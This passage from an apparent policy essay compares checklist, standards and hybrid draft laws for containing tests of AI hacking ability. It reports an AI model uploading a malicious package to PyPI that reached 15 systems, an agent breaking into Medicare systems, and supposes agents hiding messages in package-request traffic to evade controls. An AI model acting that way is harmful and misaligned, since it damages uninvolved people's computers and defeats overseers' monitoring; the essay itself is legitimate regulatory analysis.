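> Anyone who runs software likely to damage other people's computers must contain it by applying the controls on detonation chambers and on threatening outgoing traffic in the current edition of NIST SP 800-53.

The hybrid draft has an AI trigger, a neutral duty, an annex that an agency can revise, and a review date:

> 1. A company that tests an AI system able to run code or use a network must take reasonable care to keep the test from entering or damaging computers whose owners have not agreed to take part. The company owes this duty even if someone else runs the test for it.
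>
> 2. The agency must publish an annex of measures for tests of hacking ability. Companies must follow the annex, but doing so does not by itself prove reasonable care.
>
> 3. Each measure in the annex lapses three years after the agency last confirmed it. Every three years the agency must advise the legislature whether to amend section 1.

The sentence about someone else running the test comes from Anthropic's experience with its testing partner. During those tests, one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. If the law bound only whoever operated the machines, developers could avoid liability for their riskiest tests by having someone else run them.

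The drafts would have applied differently to the incidents of 2026. Under the checklist draft, OpenAI could have argued that it complied on the main point, since its test machines had no direct internet connection. The standards draft would have worked better, because its control on outgoing traffic covers attacks that leave by an indirect route. The hybrid draft would have let a court ask why the tests resumed after several warnings. It is also the only draft that clearly covers the Medicare break-in, in which the agent wasn't taking a hacking test and nobody had thought it likely to damage anything.

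### Four changes

Now suppose that each draft becomes law and the world changes around it.

| Change | Checklist draft | Standards draft | Hybrid draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model design | Fails | Holds | Holds, with some useless work |
| Cheap training | Fails | Holds, but few people know it applies to them | Holds for companies, misses individuals |
| A standard left unrevised | Frozen from the start | Fails | Weakens |
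| A regulator short of staff | Holds best | Weakens | Fails quietly |

In 2030, the best hacking system might be a team of twenty models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, that exchange strings of numbers instead of sentences. No single model would reach the checklist draft's threshold, so the developer would have no duties under it. Even if the threshold were lower, there would be no written reasoning to scan. The standards draft would still apply because it depends only on whether the software is dangerous, and blocking hostile traffic works the same way whatever sends it. The hybrid draft would also still apply, since the team can run code. But if its annex required companies to scan written reasoning, they would have to keep running a useless scanner until the agency removed the measure or it lapsed. An option to use an equally effective alternative, like the one in the FTC's Safeguards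 Rule, would let them stop sooner.

If the price of computing falls until a medium-sized firm can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the checklist draft would cover hundreds of firms with unremarkable models and still miss efficient, dangerous models below that threshold. The standards draft would adapt without amendment, but it binds "anyone", so a student who trained a capable hacking model over a weekend would be breaking the law, even without having heard of SP 800-53. It would also bind every security firm that opens suspicious files as part of its work, whether or not it uses AI.

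The hybrid draft would by then cover most software companies, though "reasonable care" requires little of a firm testing a harmless assistant. The more serious problem is that the draft applies only to companies. That limit made no difference when only large firms could train dangerous models. Once students and volunteers can train them too, the law would not cover them until the legislature amended section 1, and the three-year report would prompt legislators to consider that change without requiring them to make it.

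Suppose NIST leaves both controls unchanged for twelve years, about as long as the Department of Homeland Security neglected its chemical guidance. Meanwhile, agents learn to hide messages in traffic that a test needs, such as requests for software packages. A company that applies the old controls exactly will still satisfy the standards draft, even if its staff know about the trick, because the draft requires only that the company follow the text of the controls.

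The checklist draft doesn't rely on an outside standard that could go without updates, but its measures are in the statute itself, so only the legislature can revise them. The annex in the hybrid draft can also become outdated, but a company that knew about an attack the annex didn't cover would still have to guard against it. Companies would dislike this because they could follow every official measure and still lose in court. That uncertainty may discourage them from investing in security at all.

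The checklist draft works best when the regulator is short of staff. An inspector, or an auditor paid by the developer, can check fairly quickly whether a machine has an internet connection. Inspectors can also check the NIST controls, but under the standards draft they must first find out who is running dangerous software, and they will miss a company that describes its test as harmless.

The hybrid draft requires the most work from its regulator, which must judge reasonable care, write the annex and confirm each measure every three years. Ten inspectors could do this for eight frontier developers. But if cheap training brought in 2,000 firms, each inspector would have 200 of them and no time to maintain the annex. Its measures would lapse one by one until only "reasonable care" remained, and no official could say what that meant. Because the law would still be in force, its failure would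 be hard to see from outside.

A legislature could reverse the default, so that measures stay in force until the agency replaces them. The hybrid draft's measures would then survive a staff shortage, but outdated ones could also stay in force, a problem the Pentagon created for itself with Revision 2. The better default depends on how confident lawmakers are that the agency will keep its budget.

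They could also split the annex. A few measures would never lapse: no route from a hacking test to the internet, logs that the agents cannot alter, and a named person who must stop the test when a serious alarm goes unexplained. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a bill with a duty similar to the last of these. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems. More technical measures, such as how to scan a model's reasoning, would lapse unless renewed. The permanent measures would nearly match the EFF's own list, and an auditor could check them without an agency's help.

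Even a short permanent list of bans can block useful research. If researchers find a dangerous ability that they can measure only on a live network, a fixed ban would push them to skip the measurement. The law would need an exception for such cases, and the agency would need someone qualified to decide when to grant it.
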